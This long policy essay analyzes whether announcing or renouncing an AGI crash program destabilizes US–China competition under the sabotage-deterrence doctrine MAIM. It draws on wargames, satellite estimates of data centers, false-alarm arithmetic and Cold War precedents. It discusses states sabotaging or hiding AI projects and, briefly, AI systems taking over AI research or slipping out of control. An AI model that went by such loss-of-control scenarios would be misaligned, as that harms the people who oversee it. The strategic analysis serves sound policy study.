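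But a rival learns from an announcement only that a program has started, not when it will become dangerous. If Washington announced a crash program for AGI, Beijing would know whom to watch but would still have to guess how close the program was to a recursion. Planners who fear acting too late have a reason to act early, with little evidence beyond the announcement. Publishing the program's milestones would reduce this danger, which is one argument for an open program like the one Chessen and Martell proposed.

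MAIM also makes an announcement hard to interpret. If sabotage is likely to work, a state that seriously wants superintelligence has good reason to keep quiet. Delaney observes that a United States that expected effective sabotage might do best not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Chinese analysts who followed this reasoning could take a highly publicized "Manhattan Project" for a science program with a grand name, as the Genesis Mission seems to be, and worry more about what Washington has not announced. They could also conclude that the Americans do not believe China would dare to attack.

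A rival cannot threaten to sabotage a program it does not know about. If it discovers the program late, it has little time to negotiate, and anything short of a severe attack may no longer work. Hendrycks and Khoja fear a hidden, heavily protected race that ends in "panic and uncontrolled escalation".

A renunciation can help or harm, depending on how the rival uses it. So far the example assumes that the rival leaves a state alone if it holds back. Suppose instead that the rival has such poor intelligence that it also sabotages a state that holds back three times in ten. Holding back is then worth −15, which is worse than the −9 from running a badly hidden program, so the state races even though it expects to lose the project. If the state truthfully renounced a program and the rival believed it, the chance of a mistaken attack could fall to one in ten. Holding back would then be worth −5,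 and the threat of sabotage would deter the state again.

A false renunciation exploits the same trust. In the table, a state that was going to cheat anyway gains 37 points from the promise, because the rival stops looking. The rival can avoid this by becoming slower to attack after a renunciation while searching as hard as before. An honest state then gets most of the benefit, and a dishonest one gets little. This will be difficult, because the agency that searches competes for money with others that can point to threats nobody has renounced.

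Deterrence cannot work in Root's simplest model, where each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the state can avoid being sabotaged by holding back. In this model it can't, so sabotage is just part of how the countries compete.

### Three ways to race without a war

Katzke and Futerman consider the same problem from the side of the state that wants to race, and warn that rivals might attack its superintelligence project. Rivals might expect a limited attack to stay limited, and a non-nuclear attack could tempt them more because they would expect a milder response. The state could avoid a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held.

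The first is that its rivals have not yet realized what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman consider this self-defeating, since the usual reason for an American race is that China is already racing. Their answer works against advocates like Helberg, who gave that reason. It works less well against someone who thinks China has not yet realized what superintelligence could do and wants the United States to finish while that is still true.

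The second condition is that the state can mislead its rivals about its progress. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think this very unlikely, because they expect a project on this scale to be easy to spot. Soviet spies got inside even the Manhattan Project. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such projects are harder to observe than MAIM's supporters think.

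They also argue that better secrecy would not make the state safe. If spies can get in, rivals can steal the research and keep pace, so the state gains little by racing. If they cannot, rivals may turn to force. Extreme security may also put off talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places, where one attack could do more damage.

Poorly secured laboratories may do more for peace than secure ones, because a rival that can steal the latest models has little reason to bomb the place where they were made. Delaney gives this as a reason China might never resort to sabotage, since it could count on staying close behind, though its shortage of chips might keep it from competing even with identical models. But poor security would also let anyone else who could break in take powerful models.

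The third condition is that the rival thinks its chance of winning is good enough that an attack is not worth the risk. This means a very close race, in which both sides put nearly everything into building superintelligence and neither has the comfortable lead that is supposed to allow time for safety work.

Publicly announcing a crash program alerts a rival that was not paying attention and makes it much harder to hide how serious the effort is. The only one of these conditions left is a close race. Advocates who want the United States to announce a Manhattan Project and also win by a wide margin are asking for the combination that Katzke and Futerman think most likely to end in an attack. That conclusion depends on superintelligence being decisive, which Chessen and Martell deny.

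### Where is the line?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticize *Superintelligence Strategy* in a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They could find no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Wildeford and Delaney make the same point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

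Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they did name a line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has tested that threshold. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words like "reasonable". States could start with a vague line and define it more precisely in talks.

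The cyberattack example is an imperfect comparison because everyone would know if the American power grid went down, even if nobody knew in advance how the United States would respond. With AI, the rival would be unsure about the act as well as the response. The difference between AI-assisted research and a recursion is how much people still do inside the laboratory, which a satellite cannot photograph. Hendrycks and Khoja's line is sensible in terms of danger, but it is among the hardest to see from outside. They concede that a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations. If so, an official announcement of an "AGI program" would be a poor trigger, even though it would be the easiest event to observe.

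A state also needs time to respond to a rival's project. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, so a state would notice only once its rival was far past the line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years. Delaney thinks MAIM can work only if progress falls in a middle range of speed, because China will not notice in time if it is too fast, and the United States may never gain a lead large enough for China to fear if it is too slow.

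Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that states could build ways of checking on each other and use them to enforce earlier lines with a wider safety margin. This gets around the problem of speed, but it makes the argument partly circular, because deterrence needs visibility and they also argue that states will not hurry to accept inspections unless a deterrent gives them a reason to. They propose starting with spying, which states already do, and replacing it with agreed checks over time. The early stage is then the most dangerous, since each side would be making threats based on whatever its spies happened to find.

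### Would anyone believe the threat, or be stopped by it?

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat was credible. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target state can deter sabotage, citing the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation.

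Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is easy to disrupt for now. It depends on huge, hot data centers that are hard to put underground, on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years, and on laboratories with very lax security. Fixing all this would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research. Their argument is a stronger answer to doubts that sabotage would work than to doubts that a government would dare to order it.

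MAIM's defenders cite the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks as evidence that vague threats work, but the example also counts against them. Wildeford and Delaney cite essentially the same policy to show that China would hesitate to sabotage American projects. If the threat protects the American power grid, it should also protect important American data centers. Beijing could make the same threat, and Hu Xijin has already asked it to treat an attack on Chinese data centers as a declaration of war. MAIM needs threats to sabotage AI projects to be more believable than threats to retaliate for sabotage, and its defenders have not shown why they would be.

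Wildeford and Delaney object that it might be impossible to tell who had carried out an attack, whereas a country under nuclear attack would know. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation, so fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who broke its project. That is right about prevention, but they also want early, mild sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. A training run that fails for no known reason doesn't show this, and engineers might take the failure for a bug. Sabotage that communicates a warning can't also be untraceable, so it brings back the risk of retaliation.

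Another objection is that the threat might not stop a determined racer even if everyone believed it. Rehman and colleagues point out that halting a program leaves a state essentially as badly off as having it wrecked, since it loses the program either way. In the earlier example, giving up would then be worth −50, the same as being hit, so racing would be better if it had any chance of success. Better visibility would not help unless it made disruption certain.

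A state might halt its program rather than have it sabotaged because sabotage might lead to a wider war, which would be worse than losing the program, or because its rival might halt too. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown. He expects the United States would escalate if China kept racing while sabotaging American projects. On this view, MAIM needs an offer of mutual limits as well as a threat of sabotage, and China would have to let outsiders see enough of its projects to know it was keeping its side of the deal.

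Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a state that kept racing despite it. That state would have to spend resources protecting its data centers, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored demands for transparency and fortified its projects, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state that expected such a response would keep racing regardless of the consequences.

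The RAND critics worried most about misjudgment. Because neither side could tell when the critical moment had come, each would watch the other with near paranoia, and the outcome "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also noted that the first state to reach superintelligence might be able to block an attack. That possibility pushes rivals to decide sooner whether to attack, when the evidence is weaker.

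Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states into early attacks whether or not anyone had named the situation, so MAIM does not cause the danger. They say their proposals for talks about red lines, graduated responses and inspections would reduce it. This is a fair answer to the charge that they invented the problem, but a weaker defense of the doctrine itself. Two governments that had publicly promised to sabotage each other's projects would train for sabotage, plan for it and expect it, and would interpret each other's moves accordingly. It would be useful to compare states that make the threat openly with states that merely keep the option, but neither side of the debate has done so in any detail.

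Delaney offers one of the few numerical estimates. He puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment at about 70 percent, the chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage at about 60 percent, and the chance that the United States then backs down at about 60 percent. Each estimate assumes that the previous condition holds, so they can be multiplied, which gives roughly 25 percent. But the second condition counts only successful attacks, so the estimate excludes the outcome MAIM's supporters hope for, in which the threat of sabotage deters any bid for AI dominance and no attack takes place.

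### What happened when people played it out

There has been no real case of a state sabotaging another's bid for superintelligence, so the nearest thing to evidence comes from games. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise about the race to advanced AI, players usually form four teams representing governments, such as China and the United States, and large technology companies. Its facilitators have drawn conclusions from 43 games they ran over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers have grown more worried about this over time.

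Katzke and Futerman cite the same game and say that the runners-up "regularly" end up in direct military conflict, a stronger claim than "sometimes". They also report the facilitators' explanation that, without an existing treaty on what states may do to each other once such AI arrives, the state that is behind can see the leader's deployment as an existential threat and feel justified in attacking.

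These results support one half of MAIM, since people playing leaders of lagging states do resort to force, as Hendrycks and colleagues predicted. But in those games the leading state had raced anyway, so the prospect of attack had not deterred it. Its players may not have expected an attack, or may have thought they could finish before one came. Unlike real governments, players of a game about transformative AI already accept that such AI is possible, so the game cannot show whether Chinese or American leaders would recognize the danger in time.

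The companies in the game create a second visibility problem. Axios quotes the game's developers as finding that technology firms tend to stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. A government could therefore be wrong about its own country's program, and might sincerely assure a rival that nobody at home was close to a recursion because its companies had told it so.

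RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called Two Moonshots. The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

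Washington might react to the same Chinese announcement hurriedly and forcefully, or slowly and through normal procedures, depending on which definition its officials adopted. Beijing could not predict which, and a threat of sabotage is much less useful when even the people who would carry it out can't say what would trigger it. A reaction that skips normal procedures also leaves out some of the people whose job is to check the intelligence. The exercise covered only American decisions, and a one-party state might settle on a definition sooner, though not necessarily a better one.

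### Hiding from an attack, or staying visible to prevent one

RAND's critics have since proposed alternatives that rely on surviving an attack instead of threatening one. Mazarr calls his *Resilient Equilibrium*. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and take years to produce real advantages. If so, there will be no single moment when one country could impose its will on everyone else, and no reason to start a war to prevent it. He expects smaller and more frequent dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen or systems slipping out of control.

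Under Mazarr's strategy, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also learn as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Most important, it would make its society and its AI industry hard to cripple, partly by hiding, dispersing and defending its facilities. Mazarr says this restores the real logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side being able to survive a first strike and answer it. In his view, MAIM reverses that logic by institutionalizing the first strike.

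Mazarr's plan includes a promise not to sabotage the other side's projects. A state planning an attack could make the same promise, and Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. Still, the promise would give the other side less reason to hide its program, which a promise to forgo a crash program would not do. The two promises might work better as a trade, with one state limiting its program and the other giving up its threat to attack it.

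Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Karl Mueller was one of the three original RAND critics. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever course the technology took. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. If it worked, and American leaders expected to withstand whatever a Chinese crash program produced, an announcement from Beijing would give them less reason to race in response or to attack.

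Such measures can look threatening to a rival. In the earlier example, racing was worth 39 points to a state that hid its program, so that the rival's chance of noticing fell to 0.5. Racing would be worth almost as much, about 33 points, if the state left the program in plain view but dispersed and fortified it so that an attempt to disrupt it would succeed only half the time. A rival that relies on sabotage for its safety therefore has to treat both hiding and fortifying as preparation for a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja would take a refusal to stay exposed as evidence of hostile intent, while Mazarr recommends the same steps to calm things down.

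Delaney lists directly conflicting policies for people who favor MAIM and people who would rather have the United States race. He suggests that the first group could build data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is going on. The second group could harden data centers and learn to spread training over many sites. A company deciding how well to guard its laboratory would therefore be favoring one of these strategies, probably without meaning to.

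Mazarr's plan also contains this conflict, because he wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese programs while it conceals parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would be hiding what the other most needed to see. Mazarr can reply that a country can hide where its facilities are without hiding what they do. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile submarines without being able to find them at sea. But the danger from a submarine depended mostly on how many missiles it carried, whereas the danger from a data center depends on what is running inside it. Checking that requires people or instruments inside the data center. The verification methods that Hendrycks and Khoja favor include confirming where hardware is located, which a dispersed and hidden system would be designed to prevent.

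If superintelligence comes gradually, a rival that can't reach an American data center has lost little, because nothing being built there was about to be decisive. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a small lead into a huge one, the rival has lost its only means of stopping a disaster, so it would have to act before the facility is finished. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader defending MAIM drew that conclusion and suggested that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data center.

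Katzke and Futerman draw on a study by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman of why arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects could avoid this dilemma because they would be separate from ordinary AI and the rest of the economy. They suggest keeping the computers used to train superintelligence apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could examine one group without learning about the other. They warn that such inspections would become harder if developers learned to train these systems across many separate sites, as a state trying to survive an attack would want to do.

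## How much of a rival's AGI program can be seen from outside?

Outsiders can learn much about the resources an AGI program would need but little about what it has achieved. They can photograph buildings, estimate power use, count chip sales, notice who has changed jobs and test the models a company publishes. Without a spy or a leak, they cannot learn which algorithms a laboratory uses, what its unreleased models can do or what the work is for. A threat of sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends mostly on these hidden facts.

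| Sign | How outsiders learn of it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | Satellite images, local government notices | What the computers inside are doing |
| Power supply | Cooling equipment, company statements | Which chips use the electricity |
| Chip purchases | Sales estimates, leaks | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Hiring | Job moves, scientists who stop publishing | What the new team has orders to build |
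| Published models | Anyone can test them | How much better the unpublished ones are |

### Reading a data center from orbit

Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, has published some of the most detailed work of this kind. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from commercial satellite images, starting with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power a building can handle. They left out one of the three zones because it had far fewer cooling towers, though its buildings were nearly identical. They concluded that three of the four buildings in the other zones were running, partly because the images showed water vapor above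 a tower and colored ghosts around the fans, which meant the blades were turning.

Because no image showed the chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. That gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, which analysts use as a unit of measurement. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000.

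The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even though it covers a single site whose location everybody knew. But the estimate was precise enough to compare Horinger with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity as the central estimate for Horinger. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

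Construction is also visible long before a data center starts running. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. A crash program that needed new buildings would probably attract attention a year or more before it had any computers. Taking over company data centers, which Chan named as a warning sign, would involve no construction, though the companies and their customers would notice.

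The Horinger estimate relies partly on Chinese statements and would be less certain without them. Huawei's documents describe servers meant mainly for training and running large models, and a local government announcement helped date the completion of another building.

Nobody has examined most sites this closely. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the more than 60 sites in Epoch's catalogue held about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power in July 2026. Governments lack good figures even on their own data centers. In November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration proposed a yearly survey of about 1,400 data center operators to replace its estimates of their power use (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026).

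Analysts can also estimate the maximum number of chips a country could make. Epoch AI calculated that Huawei's output in 2028 would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need as it could get in China. This helps in judging a Chinese claim to have overtaken the United States in chips, but it doesn't count the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy or rent abroad, or show how any of the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which requires sellers to identify their buyers.

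### What chips and buildings do not reveal

In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold wrote that chips, computing power and data centers may be poor proxies for AI progress. New algorithms, new model designs and better use of data could matter just as much and are far harder to observe.

Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Financial markets fell. Arnold quotes the national security outlet The Cipher Brief, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. The outlet inferred that the intelligence agencies had not done enough research to warn them.

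Officials' surprise at DeepSeek's R1 is weak evidence that intelligence agencies missed it, since officials can be surprised by something an agency told them. DeepSeek had also published the model underlying R1, with a detailed technical report, a few weeks earlier. Part of the failure may have been that too few people in Washington read the report. R1 is still a good example of how chip counts can be a poor proxy for capability, because a count of DeepSeek's chips would not have predicted it. It is weaker evidence about how long a company can keep a strong model secret, because DeepSeek released R1 openly.

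Arnold's case became stronger in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

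Vladimir Nesov, one of those outsiders, explained his mistake in the replies to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. He had estimated that one group of Claude models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is at least three times too high if he and Anthropic count operations the same way. He also pointed out that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest models may have used more.

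A rough calculation shows that a site's size is a poor guide to what its owner could train there. Epoch rates Horinger at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second in low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic. If the chips averaged 30 percent of that speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 24 days, or in about seven weeks at the slower 16-bit precision. Horinger, with a fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity, could therefore match the computing behind most of 2026's Claude models in under two months. The resulting model might not be as good as Claude, because quality also depends on methods and data, so even an observer who knew every chip on the campus could not predict how good it would be.

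Better training data is one of these hidden ingredients, because satellites can't show that a company has cleaned up its data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so they might have missed methods that help only at large scale.

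Even an evaluator with access to a laboratory's internal data can struggle to judge its progress. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, used such data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was studying how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is close to the line that Hendrycks and Khoja want rival states to watch. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge the same question with much less information.

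Anyone can test a rival's published models, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that their abilities are getting harder to measure. A single stolen statistic wouldn't help much either. Pretraining loss, for example, measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three successive Claude models, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so a spy who had only the loss figures would have seen almost no progress.

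### Speed, scattered laboratories and spying

Arnold's second problem is speed. Horinger went from cleared land to a running building in twenty months, but a laboratory can adopt a better algorithm with no visible change. If a breakthrough could arrive between one intelligence report and the next, a state that suspects its rival is close must either wait for better information or attack without it. Arnold describes how this could get worse if each side expects the other to attack when it thinks a breakthrough is near, because each would then want to attack first.

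Arnold also notes that the work is scattered, which makes it harder to monitor. He counted at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied European countries. This is a bigger problem for monitoring an industry than a crash program, because outsiders can look for the change when a program gathers chips and researchers in a few places. The difficulty returns if a government runs its program through many companies at once, as the USCC proposed.

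Finally, spying can cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. An agent who steals files to learn how close a rival is to superintelligence also brings home research that could speed up their own country's program. The rival can't tell whether the agent wanted to monitor its progress or take its research, so it has to assume the worse. Botched spying missions came close to causing dangerous escalation even during the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow tacitly gave each other some leeway to spy. Arnold also expects disinformation that makes a program look less advanced than it is.

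Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, because American security is lax and an open society puts more limits on counterintelligence. He thinks Washington's main offsetting advantage is that Chinese companies increasingly publish their models. The October 2026 proposal to restrict exports of China's largest models could reduce that advantage.

### Could a superintelligence project be hidden?

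Supporters of MAIM, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a superintelligence project to be easy to spot. Kaplan's figures weaken this claim, but less than they seem to, because the final training run is only part of the work. Researchers also need computing power to test the ideas that make the run efficient, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A state that wanted to overtake every rival quickly would therefore want a great deal of it, even if the final run were modest.

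Many algorithmic improvements also work well only at large scale, so a small project would miss some of the benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Davidson thought this effect would be only a minor drag on any runaway progress from better software alone. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms, which would leave 20 to 40 percent for more computing and data.

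A rival could probably see very large construction projects without recognizing them as part of an AGI program. In early December 2026, Colossus 2 had 1,246 megawatts of power capacity for its computers, and Elon Musk said it would double in about 30 days, according to TMTPost's *Musk: Colossus 2's IT Power Capacity Will Double in About 30 Days*. The planned increase is roughly seven times Horinger's capacity of about 170 megawatts. An American crash program could therefore add as much capacity as Horinger has without standing out from ordinary commercial expansion.

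In China, the same addition would stand out much more, since Horinger is already one of the country's largest AI sites. American programs are therefore easier to spy on but harder to tell apart from commercial work, while Chinese programs are easier to spot in satellite images but harder to infiltrate. Neither government sees enough to be sure what the other is doing.

### Most alarms can be false

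Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is about to pull ahead, or they might miss a powerful new model design altogether. Which mistake is more common depends on how rare real breakthroughs are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 5 percent chance each year of crossing a dangerous line, such as letting AI systems take over AI research. An intelligence agency detects 80 percent of crossings and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. In 1,000 years, the rival crosses the line 50 times and the agency catches 40 of them. The agency also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950 years, so only 40 of its 135 alarms, about 30 percent, are real.

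If a government ordered sabotage at every alarm, seven in ten of its attacks would be on a rival that had not crossed the line. It might attack anyway, knowing this. If a successful attack on a real bid prevents a loss and does no other harm, attacking is worth the risk whenever losing the race would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as a mistaken attack. Leaders who expect losing to mean permanent subordination would easily judge it that bad. The absence of an alarm is far more informative, because the rival has crossed the line in only about 1 percent of years without one.

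Catching every crossing would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 34 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 2 percent instead would raise it to about 68 percent. A second alarm from an independent source with the same accuracy would raise it to about 77 percent, but independent sources are hard to find. Chip purchases, construction and power use are all signs of a crash program, but a large commercial expansion could easily increase all three at once.

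### What this does to statements

Planners interpret an alarm in light of what they already believe, which depends partly on public statements. In the table, where all the numbers are invented, an announced crash program raises the expected yearly chance that the rival will cross the line to 25 percent, and a renunciation lowers it to 1 percent if planners believe it. The better intelligence has a 95 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

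| What the rival has said | Chance before an alarm | Chance that an alarm is real, poor intelligence | Chance that an alarm is real, better intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renounced a program, and planners believe it | 1% | 7% | 49% |
| Nothing | 5% | 30% | 83% |
| Announced a program | 25% | 73% | 97% |

With poor intelligence, planners could conclude from the same satellite image that the danger is probably real or almost certainly not, depending on what the rival had said. With better intelligence, they would take an alarm seriously even after a promise they had believed. Planners with poor intelligence therefore have to rely more on statements, even though they are less able to catch a false one. If the rival would make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it, they should not have lowered their estimate to 1 percent, and the resulting 7 percent is too low.

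Outsiders can check an announcement of an AGI crash program more easily than a renunciation of one. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines remarks by DeepSeek's founder in a leaked transcript, and whether another Chinese company, Meituan, could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Analysts can test a claim like that against what the hardware can do. Similarly, they can test an announcement of a crash program by looking for the money and construction it would require, as the small Genesis grants suggest. A renunciation concerns purpose, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

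Companies face the same difficulty when they try to be open. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee them, and how the company divides its computing power. A foreign analyst would want to know all three, but would have to take the company's word for them until someone independent could check.

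IT Home's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) had brought Kaplan's disclosure to Chinese readers by the next day. It quoted another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, who acknowledged that laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons. Analysts in both countries now have a better basis for estimating how much computing a leading model needs, but only because an American company chose to tell them. An analyst in Beijing who suspected that Anthropic wanted to mislead Chinese competitors could not check the figure from outside.

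## How were past announcements and renunciations of crash weapons programs read?

Historians can read some government files from the Cold War, so they can compare what a government announced or renounced with what its rival believed and what its own laboratories were doing at the time. Analysts in Washington and Beijing cannot make that comparison today because they do not have access to each other's files. Some Cold War files also remain closed. Russia, for example, still keeps the papers of the Soviet biological weapons program secret, so outsiders know about it mainly from defectors, interviews and memoirs.

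### Khrushchev's boasts and the missile gap

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet news agency announced that the country had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The claim was true, and in October a rocket of the same type put the Sputnik satellite into orbit. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then began to exaggerate. Early in 1959 he claimed that Soviet factories were producing ICBMs in series. That November he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

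Many Americans believed Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles. In 1958 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because American U-2 spy planes had not found the missiles. But the flights were secret until May 1960, so he could not publish this evidence, and they covered only part of the Soviet Union, so he could not be certain.

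By September 1961, satellite photographs had led US intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians now think about four were ready for use. Kennedy expanded the American missile force anyway. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, yet the administration sped up missile submarine construction and doubled the capacity to make Minuteman missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen.

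Khrushchev's boasts don't explain the whole American missile buildup, since the armed services and their contractors wanted the missiles for their own reasons. But by trying to look strong without paying for it, he helped the people in Washington who wanted a buildup that he could not match for years. When better evidence arrived, American officials lowered their estimate of Soviet missiles much more readily than their own missile budget.

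### Reagan's missile shield

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced a research program to find ways of shooting down Soviet missiles. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. Some Americans still credit it with winning the Cold War by confronting Moscow with an arms race it could not afford.

Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response to the American missile defense plan from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry. In public, Soviet leaders immediately accused Washington of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. Even a shield that would fail against a full Soviet attack worried them, because it might stop the few missiles that survived an American one. In private, they did little about the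 plan at first. Kataev's notes on the agenda of the commission that coordinated the arms industry list about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none of which dealt with the plan.

Tests of American hardware got a quicker response. On November 13, 1984, the US Air Force conducted its second test that year of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter plane. Two weeks later the Soviet government approved a similar weapon. Its makers used the old argument that the Soviet Union needed whatever the Americans had, and did not mention SDI as a reason.

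Soviet scientists had worked on laser weapons, with mixed results. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of such weapons before about 2000. The defense industry asked for a program to match SDI anyway, and on July 15, 1985, the leadership approved one. It covered ground-based missile defenses and weapons in space, and most of its projects had begun years earlier. Officials had added the Mir space station and a set of navigation satellites to the list, probably because projects labeled anti-SDI got funding more reliably.

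An announcement can therefore speed up a rival's weapons work without convincing anyone there that the announced program will succeed. Reagan's announcement of SDI gave Soviet weapons designers an argument for projects they already wanted. They did not have to change their minds about American intentions, as planners in a trust dilemma would. Podvig concludes that SDI emboldened the people in Moscow who benefited from the arms race. Chinese chipmakers and AI laboratories could likewise use an American crash program to argue for their own projects, whatever Chinese leaders thought of AGI.

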